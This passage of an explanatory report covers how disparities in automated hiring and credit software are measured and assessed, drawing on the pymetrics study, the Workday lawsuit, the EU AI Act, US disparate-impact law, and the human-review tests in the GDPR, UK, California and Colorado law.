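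Whether the conditional figure should replace the overall one depends on why the departments have different numbers of places. The invented university gave department X 72 places and department Y 24 for the same number of applicants. If Y trains people in expensive laboratories, the department may be a good explanation for the difference in acceptance rates. If the university has given Y too few places because it values the subjects that men tend to choose, it disadvantages women through its allocation of places. Every number in the table would be the same in both cases, so no statistic can establish whether department is a legitimate condition.

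The company in the accountant's case used such a condition when it counted only applicants with an accounting certificate. Among them, women are 35% of those rejected and 35% of those who went forward, so the conditional disparity is zero. The company could go further and compare only people with equally unbroken careers, but that would remove what she is complaining about from the comparison. If the company compared only applicants who are identical in everything the software looks at, the method would clear any program that doesn't use sex directly, because those applicants would get the same score whether they were men or women.

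Wachter and colleagues want every company to report conditional demographic disparity, with judges choosing the conditions. They warn against searching through every possible condition for a disparity. An auditor who tests 100 attributes of a perfectly fair system, using the usual significance threshold, should expect about five false alarms. They advise auditors to test a group by itself only if there was already reason to suspect bias against it, and otherwise to combine the results, as in the Berkeley average.

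### Measures that need true outcomes

A lender might object that it refuses more people in one group because fewer of them would repay, and that a measure that ignores repayment makes accurate decisions look unfair. Computer scientists have other measures that take repayment into account. *Equalised odds* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and that the same is true of people who wouldn't. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a weaker version called equal opportunity, which compares only the people who deserved a favourable decision. *Calibration* requires a given score to correspond to the same repayment rate in every group. If 80% of the people with a certain score repay in one group, 80% of those with that score should repay in the others.

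A lender usually can't satisfy both calibration and equalised odds. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. In both groups, the software approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, so it satisfies equalised odds. It approves 56 people in the first group, of whom 48 (86%) repay, and 38 in the second, of whom 24 (63%) repay. An approval is a much weaker sign of repayment in the second group, so the software is not calibrated. The lender could correct this by being stricter with the second group, but it would then refuse more people there who would have repaid, which would break equalised odds.

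This conflict comes from arithmetic, not bad programming. Both requirements can hold if the groups repay at the same rate or the software predicts perfectly, but not otherwise. The same lender fails the four-fifths rule, because its approval rates of 38% and 56% give an impact ratio of 0.68. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most for a loan, because the formulas don't determine that.

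A more basic problem is that the example assumes the lender knows who would repay. A real lender learns this only about the people it approves. Similarly, the employer that rejected the accountant can't tell whether that was a mistake, because it will never learn how well she would have done the job. It may have performance ratings for the people it hired, but the managers who gave those ratings may be prejudiced. Wachter and colleagues point out that the tests European courts use need no record of true outcomes. Courts can therefore apply these tests to far more decisions, but the tests ignore how good the applicants were.

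### A hiring tool that looked fair on average

Bommasani and colleagues, from Stanford and two other American universities, studied data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers by having them play computer games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

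For each employer, the software learned to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role from that of random people in the pymetrics database. It then scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues assume the others were rejected, which is reasonable because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications and few recruiters would have looked at people the software had not recommended.

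Researchers at pymetrics had already analyzed all applications together and published their results, finding nothing that would prompt scrutiny under American law. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule.

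They then tested each position separately, as the American guidelines expect employers to do. A position counted as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Black applicants faced adverse impact in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%. Those positions were popular and received more than a quarter of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the software had recommended applicants from both groups in these positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

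In an interview with Dunham (2026) for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained how an average can hide a disparity. A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the two effects would cancel out. Dividing the data by position reveals the disparity, whereas in the Berkeley paradox dividing the data by department made one disappear. Grouping the positions by occupation still hid the disparity in most cases. Management jobs as a whole had an impact ratio of 0.87 for Black applicants, but about one in seven management positions showed adverse impact.

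So many separate tests could produce false alarms by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues apply a correction that limits the share of false alarms. The correction lowers the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. This adverse impact appeared even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model before using it, and outside researchers paid by the company had confirmed this for seven models. Presumably the people who later applied differed from those on whom the company had tested its models.

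The findings do not show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted success at work, so they could not test equalised odds or calibration, or say whether a fairer method would have served the employers equally well. The study also covers only one vendor, whose method is unusual, and applies an American standard to applicants around the world, whose most common city was London. It is still strong evidence that an average can conceal large disparities in particular jobs.

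New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It does not cover disability or age, the basis of Mobley's collective claim against Workday. It also doesn't examine whether the tool predicts good work. The city's guidance describes a vendor that gives an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues interpret its worked example to mean that the auditor combines all the data before calculating the ratios. An employer could then publish a ratio of 0.9 for a tool that has a much lower ratio in its own finance department.

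Headlines about tools "passing" these audits are also misleading, because the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. Some tools are never audited. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers use their discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that auditors measure every position separately. This would be a clear improvement, although many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test.

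### Missing data and small groups

Calculating any disparity measure requires knowing who belongs to which group. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had not given their race and 52% had not given their sex. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the analysis for Black applicants. They expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact, which is probably true of the number of people affected. The percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race on a form may differ from people who leave it blank.

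European employers often have no such data because of data protection law, and American regulators are now collecting less of it. Since 1966 large companies have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers to the EEOC each year. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish these reports, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to end them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The agency's case rests partly on the burden on employers, which it estimates at 5.2 million hours and roughly $273 million a year, according to the National Law Review.

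These reports were never ideal for testing software, because they describe the people a company employs, not those who applied, and so contain no selection rates. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to accept a case against an Alaskan salmon cannery that relied on the high share of nonwhite workers in its cannery jobs and the low share in its better jobs. Such figures do not show that any particular hiring practice caused the difference. A separate EEOC proposal may therefore matter more. It would end employers' duty to keep records that let them analyse their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

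An auditor without this information could guess it, for instance by estimating ethnicity from names and addresses. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and chose not to guess. Guessing tends to make disparities look smaller than they are. Suppose a tool accepts 60% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size, an impact ratio of 0.5. An auditor who misclassifies a random quarter of each group will measure rates of 52.5% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.71. With somewhat more errors or a somewhat smaller true gap, the tool would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

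Software can treat racial groups differently even without data on anyone's race. The pymetrics games contained no names, schools or hobbies that might hint at a person's background, but the disparities still appeared. A company that deletes race from its records may leave a disparity in place and lose the means of finding it.

An auditor who knows everyone's race and sex can still miss a disparity by looking at each of them separately. Suppose 25 white men, 25 white women, 25 black men and 25 black women apply for a job, and the software accepts 10 of the white men, 20 of the white women, 20 of the black men and 10 of the black women. It has accepted 60% of each sex and 60% of each race, so both comparisons show parity. But it has accepted only 40% of black women and 40% of white men, compared with 80% of black men and 80% of white women.

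The remedy is to test the combinations, but the groups soon become tiny. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. Divided evenly among them, the accountant and her 199 competitors would form groups of fewer than seven people, and a significance test can show little about a group that small. The people most exposed to this kind of disadvantage are therefore the hardest to find in the data. A court may also ask, as in *Parris*, whether the law recognises the combination at all.

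### What a group measure cannot tell one applicant

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes group measures as "population level" by construction, so even a perfect one could not explain a single decision, such as the software's low ranking of the accountant. An impact ratio of 0.54 means that women did much worse than men, but it is equally consistent with her having lost her place because of the three-year gap or because of a weak answer on the form.

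Group measures also miss people whom the same software repeatedly turns down. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics were recommended for none of them, which is more than they would expect if each position had judged people independently. They compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, repeated rejection was about as common as independent decisions would produce. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, and some employers shared the same model. If the people rejected everywhere had no protected characteristic in common, every position could have had an impact ratio of exactly 1 while rejecting the same people.

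## How a statistical warning reaches someone who can judge it

An employer could calculate its disparities every night and still use an unlawful ranking for years if the figures never reached someone who understood them and had the authority to act. Wachter and colleagues propose an "early warning system" in which software would routinely produce the same figures for every automated system, chiefly conditional demographic disparity, and people would interpret them. A company could then find possible discrimination before it harmed anyone. If a dispute reached court, both sides would start from the same evidence, and the claimant would not have to pay to produce her own.

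The proposal deliberately leaves many decisions to people. Its figure measures the size of a disparity but sets no threshold for passing, and Wachter and colleagues reject systems that would detect, evaluate and correct discrimination without guidance from the courts. They say less about what happens after the figure is calculated and before a case reaches court, although most assessments will never go beyond that stage because few people sue.

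### From an alert to a decision

Suppose the accountant's employer adopts the proposal. The gap between women and men in the ranking for the accounting job triggers an alert to a company lawyer who specialises in equality law.

Even this first step can fail. Some gap between groups turns up in nearly every hiring round, so a company that fills 500 jobs a year would get hundreds of alerts unless someone set a minimum gap for triggering one. Whoever set that minimum would already be deciding which disparities matter. Wachter and colleagues also leave open whether a company may withhold tests that make its system look bad.

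The alert also requires data on applicants' protected characteristics. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, originally let only the developers of "high-risk" systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to extend this permission to organisations that use AI and to developers of other systems, where strictly necessary. But the permission is optional, so a company that doesn't want to know whether its system is biased can choose not to collect the data.

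Once the lawyer has the alert, she checks the comparison. The engineers tell her that the gap disappears among applicants with an accounting certificate. Of the 80 applicants without one, 58 were women, and all 80 ended up in the lower half of the ranking. Before she accepts this explanation, she should find out whether the certificate affects the ranking. An engineer can add a certificate to those 80 applications and rank everyone again. If the 80 barely move, the lack of a certificate is not why they ranked low, and the engineers have not explained the gap. If they do move, she still has to ask whether the job requires a certificate and why the advertisement didn't mention one.

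She then asks what the credit for unbroken employment is for. With a height rule, she could ask whoever wrote it, but this credit may have come from a vendor, or from a model that learned it from past hiring, and the hiring manager may never have heard of it. He will probably think of a reason anyway, perhaps that accountants who keep working stay up to date with tax rules. Wanting accountants with current knowledge is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why the software penalises a gap that ended six years ago. A reason the company wrote down before it bought the software would be better evidence than one a manager offers after seeing the disparity.

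The next step is to look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, another way to achieve the same aim that disadvantages the protected group less. Suppose the engineers test two alternatives.

| Ranking | Women who go forward | Men who go forward | Impact ratio | Estimated good accountants per 100 hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for unbroken years (current) | 35 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.54 | 80 |
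| Credit for total years, ignoring gaps | 46 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 0.85 | 80 |
| No credit for years in work | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 77 |

Counting total years finds as many good accountants as the current ranking and rejects 11 fewer women, so proposing it would help a claimant in Europe or the United States. An American claimant who proposed dropping the credit altogether would probably fail, because that works less well and US law requires an alternative that works equally well. A European court could still decide that equal treatment justifies the loss.

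The estimates in the last column are the least reliable part of the table, because the company has performance records only for people it hired, and both alternatives would bring forward people it used to reject. A trial would give better figures, but only the company or its vendor can run one. Control of the data matters most here, since the accountant can't test any alternative without the software and the other applications. If the company finds a better ranking and ignores it, it has created evidence against itself, so it has a reason not to look where the claimant has to find the alternative, as in the United States. EU law weakens that reason by making the company show that its rule is necessary.

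Finally, someone has to decide whether to keep the ranking, change it or stop using it. The lawyer usually only advises, and the managers who decide may have just signed a three-year contract with the vendor. The company should record who decided, which groups they compared, what reason they accepted for the rule and which alternatives they tried. A regulator or judge can then see where the reasoning went wrong. After any change, the company has to measure again, because the new ranking may disadvantage a different group.

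In the United States, even a well-meant change can be unlawful. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was disparate treatment, since the gap in results alone did not give the city a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to be liable for disparate impact. The city would have been in a much stronger position if it had also shown that the exam tested the wrong skills or that an equally good exam produced a smaller gap, and safer still if it had found this out before anyone took the exam.

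### Who can make the assessment

The company lawyer is only one possible expert assessor. The others know less about the company but depend on it less.

| Assessor | Expertise | Independence | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyer | Law and the business; needs help with statistics | Weak, since the company is her employer | Good, except to a vendor's software | Advises; managers decide |
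| Outside auditor | Usually statistics; legal knowledge varies | Limited, since the client pays | Whatever the client provides | Publishes or delivers a report |
| Equality body | Discrimination law; seldom software | Independent of companies, but relies on public money | Depends on its legal powers | Helps victims; some can issue binding decisions |
| Regulator | Varies by agency | Independent of companies, but governments can change its priorities | Can demand documents | Orders and penalties |
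| Court | Law; hears experts on statistics | Strong | Whatever the parties produce | Binding rulings, but only if someone sues |

The in-house lawyer's access is also a reason for caution. In the United States, a company may be able to keep an unwelcome result from the test of alternatives confidential by having its lawyers commission the test. If the in-house lawyer reports to the manager who bought the software, she also has a reason to accept a doubtful justification.

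An honest outside auditor can still mislead, because the client chooses what the auditor checks. Researchers paid by pymetrics confirmed that the company had removed bias from seven models before using them, but this was little evidence of how the models treated people who applied later. The AI Act also does not require anyone to hire an auditor for recruitment software. The software's developers check their own compliance without an outside body, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law.

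Courts have the most independence and power, but they hear only the cases people bring. Wachter and colleagues note that people across the EU rarely use complaint procedures, perhaps because they don't know about them or don't expect a worthwhile remedy. If victims also find it hard to notice discrimination by software, a system that relies on individual claims will miss most of it. Bodies that can investigate without waiting for a victim to complain therefore matter more for software than they did for height rules.

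### Equality bodies and the AI Act

Equality bodies are national institutions that promote equal treatment, help people who experience discrimination and monitor equality laws. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on the student's complaint about face recognition, is one. In 2024 the EU adopted two directives that set minimum standards for these bodies. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) covers discrimination based on ethnic origin; discrimination in employment based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation; and sex discrimination in social security and in goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination in employment and self-employment, which includes the accountant's claim.

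Both directives cover the equality bodies' independence, resources and powers, according to DLA Piper's *New binding standards for equality bodies*. Governments must also consult the bodies on relevant laws and policies, and the bodies can publish recommendations and ask what became of them, as the European Parliament's *Union of equality* explains. But each country can choose whether its equality body issues binding decisions or only opinions, so a finding that could stop a ranking in one country might only embarrass the employer in another.

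Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put the directives into national law, according to ENIL, a European network of disabled people. Not all met the deadline, and *JUL2026-NON-COM CYCLE* (2026), a list of infringement cases against Estonia, includes one over Directive 2024/1499.

An equality body with plenty of lawyers may still have no way to find out how an algorithm produced a ranking. Article 77 of the AI Act is meant to help. Originally, it let authorities that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, request the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. They had to tell the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether AI products comply, about any request. Under the amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they send the request to that regulator, which must get the material from the company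 where necessary and hand it over without undue delay. This adds a step and makes the equality body depend on another agency's cooperation. But a company may be less willing to ignore a regulator that can penalise it, and equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 77 also lets an equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system, and the authority must involve the equality body closely. In the accounting case, the tests could include running the ranking with and without the credit for unbroken employment. This is probably the most useful power in the Act for assessing discrimination, because it lets someone outside the company test an alternative.

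Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants must do the assessment, but the accountant's employer does not have to, because it is an ordinary private company.

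According to Osborne Clarke's text, the assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect and what harm it may do them. It must also describe human oversight and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. This creates a record that an equality body can request. But the list doesn't include a measure of disparity, a justification for the system's rules or a search for less discriminatory alternatives, so a bank could complete every item carefully without finding out whether its scores discriminate unlawfully.

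Most of these protections also do not apply yet. Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in hiring, credit and public benefits, including Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, an equality body can ask for documents that companies are not required to produce. Organisations will also have to tell people when high-risk software helps to make decisions about them, which would have given the accountant her first reason to ask questions. They must keep the software's logs for at least six months, but someone who begins to suspect discrimination after a year could find that the evidence has been deleted.

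Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, these duties apply to a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep using an old ranking system indefinitely without meeting the duties. The ordinary law against indirect discrimination would still apply.

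### The federal retreat in the United States

American federal agencies have stopped doing much of the work that Europe is asking its equality bodies to do. President Trump's April 2025 order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes, saying that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination.

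In a memo issued on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate-impact liability under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, is unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked whether such liability was constitutional as agencies applied it. The memo keeps a much narrower form of liability, for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Some accounts overstate the conclusion, including Bloomberg Government's report that the memo had declared disparate-impact liability unconstitutional.

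On this reading, an alert about a disparity would matter mainly as a clue to hidden intent. That would exclude a lot of algorithmic bias, because a model can disadvantage women even if nobody at the vendor or the employer meant it to. The memo also argues that an employer intentionally discriminates if it makes a neutral-looking change to alter the racial balance. Yet the statute Congress passed in 1991 makes an employer liable if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative with less disparate impact. An employer could hardly find such an alternative without looking at how each option affects different groups.

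The memo binds only the EEOC, not judges, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC has begun to act, and on 30 June it rescinded two documents that were almost 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). A private claimant can still sue an employer over a disparity, while the federal government may object to how the employer tries to reduce it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers to keep documenting why their screening is necessary.

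Private claimants have mainly lost an investigator rather than a legal right. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court, whereas a private claimant generally gets them only after a judge has found her allegations plausible. State and city laws can fill part of the gap. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City can impose penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its audit law. Someone still has to ask a judge whether a particular ranking discriminates, because neither law settles that question.

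### Mobley's case against Workday

Mobley sued in 2023, and his case has gone further than most in getting a court to examine a vendor's software. In 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, so he could seek evidence from the company that ran the screening tools without suing each employer separately. More than 15,000 other applicants have joined his age claim. It rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, so the June memo on Title VII does not directly affect it.

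In June 2026 the court let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in September, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, that the plaintiffs wanted to sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and Workday says they would include millions of applicants.

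On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, which again concern whom to compare. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them with different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, a single disparity figure for "Workday's AI" could be as misleading as the pymetrics average. That would be a reason to test each feature and employer separately, but it would not show that there is no disparity.

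Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These reports come from people who joined a lawsuit about being turned down, so one would expect rejections from both groups of employers. To learn whether the software made a difference, an expert would need to compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded in each group.

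Nobody in the case appears to have made that comparison for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data that Workday and others provided didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin thought that graduation years would probably often reveal an applicant's approximate age. The court still has no finding on whether the tools disadvantage older applicants.

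Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, according to Mills. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of them. An applicant can't find out alone whether the features did so, because Workday and the employers hold the records.

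## When the law counts a decision as made by a human

Several laws give people extra protection when software makes a decision about them, so a company needs to know when a decision counts as the software's. In the accounting case, the recruiter pressed the button that rejected the lower half of the list, but whether the law counts those rejections as her decisions depends on what she did beforehand.

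Three different recruiters could have produced the same 100 rejections, and the accountant would have received the same email from any of them. The first selects the whole lower half of the ranking and rejects it with a single click. The second opens each application for ten seconds, with its rank at the top of the screen, and agrees with the software every time, which takes her 17 minutes. The third spends ten minutes on each application, knows that the ranking rewards unbroken careers, and is free to move people up. After nearly 17 hours, she has rejected the same 100 people.

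### "Solely automated" decisions in the EU

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. A company may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers.

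Under guidelines that European data protection regulators finalised in 2018, a company cannot stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated just by putting a person between the software and the applicant. That person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. On this reading, the recruiter who clicks once has not made a human decision, and the one who gives each application ten seconds very probably hasn't either.

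Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. It said that members of a specialist team in Kraków had looked at the cases first. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept that this was enough for the decisions to count as human. Uber had not shown what the employees knew or how qualified they were, and the court thought their role was little more than symbolic. A European company that relies on its human reviewers may therefore have to prove what they did.

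SCHUFA, a German credit agency, raised a different problem because it left the final decision to banks. It supplies them with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the banks made decisions.

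In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The agency would escape Article 22 because the bank made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

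The Court did not say how strongly a bank must draw on a score. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score leads to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. By that standard the accounting ranking looks decisive, because the recruiter rejected everyone in the lower half and nobody else. It looks decisive even for the recruiter who spent 17 hours reading, but in her case the overlap is weaker evidence that the ranking decided, since a careful reader and a good ranking ought to agree fairly often. A court would want to know what she would have decided without the ranking, and nobody recorded that.

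It is also unclear how far the judgment extends to hiring software. SCHUFA calculates scores on its own account for many lenders, whereas a vendor that ranks applicants on one employer's instructions is less clearly a separate decision-maker. If the employer built the ranking itself, no third party draws on it. The gap in legal protection is also smaller in that case, because the company that rejects the accountant controls the software and can find out how it ranked her.

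### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, as the ranking does. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

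This is close to what European regulators had already said. The larger change concerns decisions made without human involvement, which EU law forbids unless an exception applies but the UK now generally permits. The company must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

A British employer therefore has less to gain from pretending that somebody read the applications, and less reason to pay anyone to read them.

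### Oversight under the AI Act

The duties in the AI Act do not depend on who made the decision. The Act exempts some tools that do not materially influence a decision, but not systems that profile people. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application in full.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

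Both articles are mainly about what the recruiter is able to do. Even if an employer bought software with a prominent override button, trained the recruiter well and gave her full authority, she could still reject the lower half with one click. A regulator might ask whether she had enough support, particularly time. But neither article sets a minimum for how closely she must examine an application, so complying with them would not prove that she made human decisions under the GDPR.

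The two articles, like the Act's other main duties for high-risk systems, will not apply to hiring, credit and public benefits until 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant in the EU has to rely on the GDPR to argue that no human really considered her application.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations specify what a human reviewer must do. From 1 January 2027, they will cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the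 authority to make or reverse the decision based on that review.

Each of these conditions rules out a different kind of empty review. A recruiter who believes that a rank of 150 measures accounting skill, when it partly measures unbroken employment, does not know how to interpret it. A recruiter who spends ten seconds on each application may understand the rank and have the authority to change the decision, but nobody could analyse nine years of experience in that time. A recruiter who reads everything but needs her manager's permission to move an applicant up arguably lacks the authority. The law firm Thompson Coburn concludes that the regulations do not describe "check the box" approval. This fits the wording, although the three conditions do not specify how long an analysis should take or which information is relevant.

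The recruiter who read for 17 hours meets all three conditions, so the ranking falls outside California's rules on automated decisions. The company does not have to give applicants the information about its software that those rules require, but discrimination law still applies to it in full.

The regulations do not cover many employers, so those employers need not consider what their recruiters did. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the regulations apply only to a business that has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small accounting firm could let software reject applicants with no human involved and still not be covered.

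California considered a wider test. Its first formal proposal, in November 2024, also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance because its output is a key factor. Businesses objected that the definition was too broad. The California Privacy Protection Agency's record of public comments includes a request to cover only systems that make final decisions using machine learning. The final rules aren't that narrow, but they no longer cover software that merely helps a person decide.

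### Colorado's "material influence"

Colorado has adopted a test much closer to the one California dropped. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software is used to "materially influence" a decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. As Zweifel-Keegan points out, the law has no minimum company size, and it covers nonprofits.

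This question about cause and effect is hard to answer for a single applicant. Whether the low rank affected the accountant's rejection depends on what the recruiter would have done without seeing the rank, and she may not know that herself.

In August 2026 the Attorney General's office published two possible versions of its rules. Ogletree (2026) reported that the office was asking for views on when a tool materially influences a decision. Both versions presumed influence in certain circumstances and let companies rebut the presumption. According to Byte Back (2026), they differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, and businesses would have found it easier to escape the law under the second.

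The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter about recruiting, quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, the presumption applies if software produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the company reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". All three recruiters saw the ranking before they rejected anyone, so the presumption applies to all of them.

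Rule 6.3 lists evidence that can rebut it. The company can show that the person who decided carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" apart from the software's output, and had enough time to do it. The person's authority to conduct an independent review and knowledge of the subject also count, as does a company decision inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the company can probably rebut it if it has evidence of the review. If the manager hires the person at the top of the ranked list without looking at anything else, the company cannot rebut it. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns that saying a human made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal".

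The company in the accounting case could not rebut the presumption for the recruiter who clicked once. The software's log would probably show how little time was spent by the recruiter who took ten seconds per application. The recruiter who read for 17 hours could help the company rebut the presumption, but she agreed with the ranking in every case, which removes one of the listed kinds of evidence. The company's position would be stronger if she had moved even a few people up from the lower half.

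The statute and this list are in some tension. If the same recruiter had read each application thoroughly and then let the rank settle the close cases, the rank would have been more than a minimal factor and would have changed some outcomes, which is what the statute means by material influence. Yet the company could produce nearly all the evidence of independence that the rule mentions. An independent review is good evidence that the software did not dictate the decision, but weaker evidence that the software had no effect.

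A company that cannot rebut the presumption has to tell the people it refuses what part the software played in the decision. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required it to describe the human's part as well. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a candidate that her automated score counted as much as the scores of the employees who interviewed her. In others, the notice states that the automated system was the sole basis for the decision. Because the draft required an accurate description, an employer whose recruiter clicked once would have had to tell the accountant something similar.

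### Whether Colorado's rules are in force

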